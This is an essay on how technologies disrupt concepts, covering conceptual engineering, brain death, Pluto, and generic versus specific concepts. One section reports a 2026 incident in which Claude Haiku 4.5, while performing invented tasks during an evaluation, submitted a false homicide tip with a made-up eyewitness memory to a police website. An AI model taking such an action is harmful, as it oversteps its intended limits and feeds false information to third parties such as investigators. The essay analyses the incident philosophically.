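The labels are compatible if they describe different people. Someone who cannot decide whether an AI system is an agent or an object faces an overlap, while someone who calls it an agent without hesitation, and would regret this on reflection, has a misaligned concept. But the label then depends on the speaker as much as on the technology, and the open letter's signatories and critics would disagree about who was making the mistake.

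The labels are still useful for finding a remedy. If a concept is missing, people can try to make one, and if two concepts compete, they can look for reasons to prefer one. But people mostly disagree about what these machines are and what anyone owes them. The labels cannot settle that question, because anyone who applies one has already assumed part of the answer. For example, a committee that began by calling robot rights a conceptual misalignment would already have decided against them.

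In his 2025 paper on language models, Löhr argues that chatbots create a new kind of responsibility gap, because anyone who makes a statement or a promise owes something to the particular person they are talking to. Many philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy through which its maker or owner speaks. Löhr accepts this for simple purchases, since a customer who orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is dealing with Amazon. But he imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning from its user and wrongly says that the sun is shining. He thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible for this error, because Amazon sold a product that works as advertised. He concludes that either chatbots do not really speak, and people have no language for what they do, or people should broaden the concept RESPONSIBILITY to include chatbots. He prefers the second option. The first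 amounts to a conceptual gap, but it seems less drastic than he suggests, since people easily understand a driver who says that the satnav told them to turn left.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The three types can be tested on a real incident from July 2026, though this application is not Löhr's or his co-authors'. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Its developer, Anthropic, had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the tip included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description", but the website contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic's instructions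 prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, among other things, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October.

The concept INFORMANT raises few problems here. An informant has information to give, and Claude had none, so the concept does not apply. There is no gap either, because the police could call what they had received a "false homicide tip". A misalignment would arise if police forces began to count software as informants and gave invented memories as much attention as witnesses' memories, but nobody has proposed this.

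The concept LIE is harder to apply. On the traditional view, a liar says something they believe to be false. On a rival view, which Löhr and at least one co-author criticised in 2022, according to PhilPeople, the test is whether the speaker can consistently deny being committed to knowing what they said. Claude had seen nobody near the scene, so the tip was false, but it is unclear whether the model had any belief about it or could commit itself to anything.

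Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model can make a statement at all. Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, argue that only something that others can sanction can make assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find weighty considerations on both sides. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot make statements, because they cannot learn or understand causal relations. That is a strong premise, given that language models routinely find the causes of software faults.

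The tip also resembles the dummy entries that programmers type into a form to test it, which nobody calls lies. LIE and TEST DATA both seem to fit the tip, and they conflict, so this is the clearest overlap in the case. If a human tester had typed the same words, investigators could have asked whether the tester meant the police to believe them. There is no agreed way to answer that question for Claude. The police and Anthropic did not need to answer it, because describing the tip as "false" and "unintended" was enough for their purposes.

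The concept RESPONSIBLE still applied well. Anthropic chose to run the test on live webpages and wrote the instructions. It could hardly have predicted the tip's wording, but a program that performs tasks on random webpages will predictably fill in some forms. The police, who did not blame Claude, said that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

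Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of incident as Claude submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have". That wording treats the model as an agent with rules to follow, which is the kind of language the DAIR critics object to. But Anthropic also notified the agencies involved and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, so talk of AI agency did not shift accountability away from the developer here. However, a company's response to a minor incident it reported itself is weak evidence of how a company would behave if it faced a lawsuit.

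Löhr's speech-act gap only partly fits the case. The proxy account gives the wrong answer about who told the police about a remembered stranger, since nobody at Anthropic meant to tell them this. Anthropic was responsible for the tip without being its speaker. But Löhr's reason for excusing the company does not apply here, because Anthropic was running its own test and had not sold the model to a customer who had agreed to wait while it learned. It remains unclear who, if anyone, made the statement, but the answer did not affect what the police had to do.

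## What should be done when a technology disrupts a concept?

Hopster and colleagues recommend conceptual engineering, which means deliberately assessing, creating, changing or replacing concepts. Kevin Scharp drafted this part of the chapter, so it is weaker evidence of Löhr's views than the sections on types and causes. Löhr gives his own answer in the companion article with Hopster, where he proposes a more modest aim for conceptual engineers than most of the field does.

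Philosophers usually contrast conceptual engineering with conceptual analysis. An analyst asks what people mean by "freedom", while a conceptual engineer asks what they ought to mean by it. Scientists and philosophers have deliberately changed concepts for centuries, but the major works on how to do it date from this century. Most conceptual engineers paid little attention to technology until recently.

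### The planet case

Hopster and colleagues distinguish three ways to engineer a conceptual scheme. People can revise a concept without turning it into a different one, replace it with one they expect to work better, or add a concept that has no ancestor. These three ways can be hard to tell apart. BRAIN DEATH was an addition, but it has DEATH as an ancestor, and people can argue about whether a heavily revised concept is still the old one.

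The chapter uses the 2006 redefinition of "planet" to illustrate three stages: a challenge, a decision and uptake. The challenge arose when astronomers discovered bodies like Pluto beyond Neptune. People had taken for granted that there were fewer than a hundred planets, but astronomers now expected to find hundreds or thousands of these bodies.

Astronomers could have accepted that the sun has hundreds of planets, but then being a planet would no longer have been special. The International Astronomical Union instead tightened the definition, and Pluto stopped being a planet. Hopster and colleagues ask whether experts alone should make such decisions or others should take part, but they leave the question open.

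Uptake means getting people to use the new concept. The chapter contains little on how to achieve this, and the planet case makes it look easier than it usually is. Many people protested Pluto's reclassification, but teachers and textbook publishers generally defer to astronomers.

Conceptual engineers also need standards for judging a concept. One standard is whether it serves social and political aims. Hopster and colleagues say the philosopher Sally Haslanger proposed, in a 2000 article, replacing "mother" and "father" with "parent". This appears to be a mistake, since the article is about gender and race, and Hopster and Löhr describe it as proposing new concepts for "woman" and "man". Another standard is how well a concept fulfils its function. The chapter leans towards this view but takes no position on what a concept's function is.

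### Does this only change the subject?

The best-known objection to such projects comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. He criticized Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, in which a philosopher gives a vague everyday term an exact, scientifically useful definition. Strawson objected that this changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. If someone asks whether people have free will, a philosopher who defines "free" as "not in prison" can prove that most people are free, but this doesn't answer the question.

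Hopster and colleagues accept the charge that redefining "planet" changed the subject. Pluto was a planet in the old sense but not in the new one, so astronomers who discuss planets now are discussing something slightly different. They argue that the change still had a point because the new subject is better for science, and that changing the subject is sometimes "exactly what is needed".

This reply works for astronomy because astronomers could drop the old question without losing anything they needed, and could judge the new definition by its use in research. With moral concepts, people usually have a stake in the original question. If users complain that a company invades their privacy, the company cannot answer them by redefining "privacy" so that its data collection no longer counts as an invasion. It may have good reasons for the new definition, but it would have to convince users that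 this is the kind of privacy they should care about. That takes a moral argument, and people who disagree about privacy will probably disagree about the argument too. "Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology" tests the reply only on planets before moving on to concepts such as JUSTICE and LIBERTY.

Another possible reply is that revising a concept need not change the topic. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, hold that two precise meanings have the same topic if they fulfil the same function. Defining "just" as "hot" would change the topic, but Rawls's theory of justice does not, because it still supplies principles for assigning rights and duties.

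They apply this to autonomous weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow assumes that people control an outcome only if they can causally influence it, and concludes that nobody controls what such a weapon does. Johannes Himmelreich thinks a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would reliably bring it about, and it would not happen without that order. A commander could therefore control what a weapon does by Himmelreich's standard but not by Sparrow's. But both philosophers use CONTROL to work out who is responsible, so on this view they are still talking about the same thing.

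This suits moral concepts better than the chapter's reply, provided that people agree on the function. However, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven also allow engineers to give a concept a new function. They cite Haslanger's argument that current concepts of race and gender serve to legitimise discrimination, which is a reason to want concepts with a different function. By their own test, a concept with a new function has a new topic, so Strawson's objection still applies to the most ambitious reforms. Haslanger (2020) argues in *How Not to Change the Subject* that the role of certain social concepts can justify critics in seeing their work as improving a concept rather than replacing it. But she admits that the point of insisting on this is "somewhat obscure".

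### Adaptation or amelioration?

Hopster and Löhr question an assumption behind most of this debate, that conceptual engineers set out to improve concepts, an aim philosophers call amelioration. Scharp, for example, judged the ordinary concept of TRUTH defective because it leads to paradoxes, and proposed a way to avoid them. Hopster and Löhr argue that people who respond to new technologies usually aim for adaptation instead. The concepts worked well enough until circumstances changed, and people want to keep them working. Hopster and Löhr compare this to sharpening a knife that has lost its edge.

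They explain the difference by dividing the ventilator story into three moments. At t1, before ventilators, doctors could tell dead patients from living ones and did not need the concept BRAIN DEATH. At t2, doctors had patients on ventilators whom they could not classify as dead or alive. At t3, doctors had the new concept and rules to go with it.

The scheme at t3 was better than the scheme at t2, because doctors could again tell the dead from the living. But Hopster and Löhr see no obvious improvement on t1, when the old concepts did everything doctors needed. They add that nobody improved the concept DEATH itself. They see the whole period as one in which medicine adapted to a new situation.

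A reviewer of the article objected that adaptation is just a kind of amelioration. Hopster and Löhr partly concede this, since preventing a conceptual scheme from getting worse is a kind of improvement. But they say it differs from the kind other conceptual engineers have in mind, because it concerns the whole scheme more than any single concept and counts as an improvement only relative to needs that have changed.

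The comparison with t1 supports their case less than they suggest. Doctors at t2 had the same concepts as doctors at t1 but different patients. They could not go back to a world without ventilators, so they had to choose between old and new concepts, and the new concepts were better for the world they were in. Anyone who thinks amelioration means picking the best available concepts can count BRAIN DEATH as an example.

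Hopster and Löhr have a stronger case when people respond to a disruption by defending a concept as it is. They list this as the solution for LOVE and AGENCY, two of their three case studies. Defending a concept takes deliberate work, but it doesn't ameliorate the concept, because the concept stays the same.

Adaptation also requires a judgement about which functions are worth saving. In the chapter, Hopster and colleagues suggest that contraceptives helped to make CHASTITY outdated, and they present its replacement as sensible. Someone who wanted only to keep existing concepts working would have tried to rescue it. Hopster and Löhr say that concepts should serve the functions people want them to serve, but in the 1960s people disagreed about which functions those were. The chapter does not take sides between the two aims, and says that conceptual changes can be "adaptations or improvements".

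### Which concepts can people design?

The book's lead editor, Van de Poel, raises the most serious challenge to the chapter's answer in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters* (2025). He agrees that engineers can judge a concept by how well it fulfils its function, but argues that they can design only specific concepts, which have a well-defined function in a particular practice. People use generic concepts, such as CONTROL, RESPONSIBILITY, FREEDOM and NATURE, in many contexts and for many purposes. The difference is one of degree, so DEMOCRATIC CONTROL is more specific than CONTROL but more generic than DEMOCRATIC ELECTORAL CONTROL.

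CONTROL is a generic concept with varied uses. In debates about self-driving cars, people use it to reduce risk and to assign responsibility. Engineers call a thermostat an example of closed-loop control because it responds to the temperature it produces. Political theorists ask whether citizens control collective decisions, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists control over one's environment among the basic human capabilities. The philosopher Jennifer Nado has suggested replacing such all-purpose concepts with several specialised ones. Van de Poel thinks people need both kinds, because they can apply a generic concept to unforeseen situations and use it to see connections between practices.

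He gives four reasons why designing a generic concept is very hard and perhaps impossible:

- **Function.** Designers need to know what a concept is for. A generic concept does so many jobs that they have no clear standard for judging a new version. A definition of CONTROL that helped courts to assign blame for car crashes might be useless to someone building a thermostat.
- **Entrenchment.** Someone who designs an electrical device can take the power supply for granted, and someone who designs a specific concept can likewise treat the surrounding concepts as fixed. But a change to RESPONSIBILITY also affects AGENCY, CONTROL and much else. A proposal that ignored these effects would either fail or do harm.
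- **Implementation.** Specialists can agree to use a technical term in a new way. Nobody has that much influence over a word that everyone uses, often without being able to say what it means.
- **Authority.** A professional body has some right to define its own terms, but nobody has that right over LIBERTY. Ronald Dworkin proposed an account of liberty that would remove its conflict with justice, and Bernard Williams objected that this suppressed a real political disagreement. Van de Poel thinks it would be authoritarian for a government to engineer such a concept.

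Designing concepts is impractical because existing concepts are entrenched and changes to them are hard to implement. Even if design worked, it would be questionable, because the concepts have no clear function and the designers lack the authority to change them.

Van de Poel accepts that generic concepts can change. He compares them to a transport system, which nobody can design from scratch as a manufacturer designs a car, but in which people can intervene. Such interventions are social and political as well as conceptual. He reads Haslanger's work on gender as an intervention of this kind. He thinks it was bound to fail as a plan to change what everyone means by "woman", but that it might eventually change the concept indirectly as an attempt to jolt people into noticing an injustice.

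#### Did the ventilator committee leave DEATH alone?

Van de Poel supports his argument with the ventilator case. He claims that the Harvard committee that proposed BRAIN DEATH succeeded because it left the generic concepts LIFE and DEATH alone. It dealt with narrower questions, such as how to treat comatose patients and when surgeons could take organs. He therefore rejects Marchiori and Scharp's account, in which experts redefined DEATH first. He says that any change to the concept of death was a side effect and affected only the medical concept.

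The committee cannot have separated the questions completely. As van de Poel notes, people considered it immoral and illegal to take organs for transplantation from living patients, so BRAIN DEATH could help surgeons only if brain-dead patients counted as dead. The committee may have avoided a general theory of death, but its new concept still depended on the old one. This suggests that people can sometimes deliberately change the boundary of a generic concept, if they do it in a small enough area.

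#### What this means for the chapter

Hopster and colleagues write that changes in society require the engineering of "many of our fundamental philosophical and moral concepts". Their examples include NATURE, AGENCY, JUSTICE and LIBERTY, which are among the most generic concepts. Van de Poel counts PLANET as specific, with the IAU as the relevant authority, so its successful redefinition is poor evidence that anyone could redesign JUSTICE. Even PLANET is not purely specific, because schoolchildren use it as well as astronomers, and some of the protests about Pluto came from people who had no say in the decision.

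A weaker form of the chapter's programme is compatible with this argument, but Hopster and colleagues would have to give up the idea that philosophers can draw up "design requirements" for JUSTICE as an engineer does for a bridge. The chapter's historical precedents include natural equality and the extension of moral standing beyond human beings. These generic concepts did change, and philosophers helped change them without controlling the result. Hopster and colleagues also call the politics of implementation an urgent topic.

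At that point the dispute is partly about the word "engineering". Van de Poel accepts that some people may go on using it loosely, but he thinks it wrongly suggests that a class of experts is in control. If he is right that people can repair specific concepts fairly easily but generic ones only with great difficulty, the disruption of generic concepts is more worrying. He raises the possibility of limiting technological development to prevent such disruption, though he also thinks generic concepts are flexible and not so easily disrupted.

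If changing a concept takes political action, people may reasonably ask whether that effort would be better spent on something else. In *What's Wrong With "Conceptual Amelioration"?*, Dror thinks that philosophers who try to make the world more just by improving concepts overstate how much conceptual change matters for social change. Dror adds that they often have no plausible account of how their proposals would catch on, and that their focus on meanings can distract from theorising about justice. If they continue, Dror argues, their work should serve ideology critique, which examines how widespread ideas help sustain injustice. Antony goes further in *Politics, Words, and Concepts*, arguing that altering concepts such as WOMAN in this way is impossible and politically unnecessary.

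Both write about social justice, and their objections apply less well to the ventilator. Doctors and families wanted an answer, so the committee did not have to persuade them that they had a problem. But Dror's point about uptake applies directly to the chapter, which leaves that question open.

### Can people prepare for disruption?

Hopster and Löhr say that people can also adapt their concepts in advance, as philosophers try to do when they debate love between humans and robots. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, Lane (2025) doubts that anyone can adapt concepts before the disruption happens. Lane's argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it means to follow a rule.

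Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein challenges the common idea that understanding a rule settles in advance how to apply it in every new case. Suppose someone has never added numbers larger than 57. Nothing in that person's past sums proves that 57 + 68 should be 125 and not 5, because a strange rule could fit all the earlier answers equally well. Lane concludes that an answer is made correct by a community's agreement about what counts as going on in the same way. Disruption occurs when that agreement breaks down. On this view, doctors in the 1960s did not lack information about DEATH, and no existing rule contained the answer they needed.

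Lane concludes that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be disruptive, because people who agree today may disagree about the next case. Lane also concludes that people can justify a response only within a community that shares standards for justification, and they lack those shared standards during a disruption. A response often counts as correct only in retrospect, if the community comes to accept it.

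The claim about prediction is too strong. Pollsters forecast elections without knowing any rule that determines how people will vote, and researchers could similarly describe a future technology to people and see whether they agree on how to classify it. The claim about justification is more troubling for the chapter, because a committee could not know that it had chosen well until others agreed. But it also creates a difficulty for Lane, who wants to allow for moral progress. If acceptance makes a response the right way to go on, then a cruel response would also be the right way to go on if a community accepted it. Lane leaves ethicists to judge which responses are progressive, but they would then need a standard other than acceptance.

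Björn Lundgren, one of the chapter's co-authors, proposes preventing disruption, and argues in *Undisruptable or stable concepts* (2024) that people can design concepts that avoid it. His case study is the definition of information security from Lundgren and Möller's *Defining Information Security* (2017). Marchiori and Sta. Maria explain in *Conceptualising conceptual resilience* (2026) that a definition listing fixed properties may fail when technology changes. Lundgren and Möller define security more abstractly, as appropriate access relative to the needs of the people concerned, so the definition still applies when those needs change.

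One advantage of this approach is that designers don't have to predict particular disruptions. But the abstraction may only move the problem, because a new technology could leave people unsure what access is appropriate. They could then keep the definition and still not know whether their information was secure. Information security is also a fairly specific concept, so the case does not show that anyone could make RESPONSIBILITY equally stable.

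Marchiori and Sta. Maria prefer to speak of resilience, which comes in degrees and can involve change. They point out that a concept nobody has challenged may have lasted only by luck, like a building that has never been through an earthquake. Concepts can resist pressure by staying the same or by adapting. A concept can also keep its function but apply to fewer cases, and their example is LIABILITY. Lawyers introduced STRICT LIABILITY for cases in which they could not or need not prove intent or negligence, such as damage done by someone's pet. The new concept took over some of the cases that LIABILITY had originally covered, and LIABILITY was still used to allocate responsibility in the rest.
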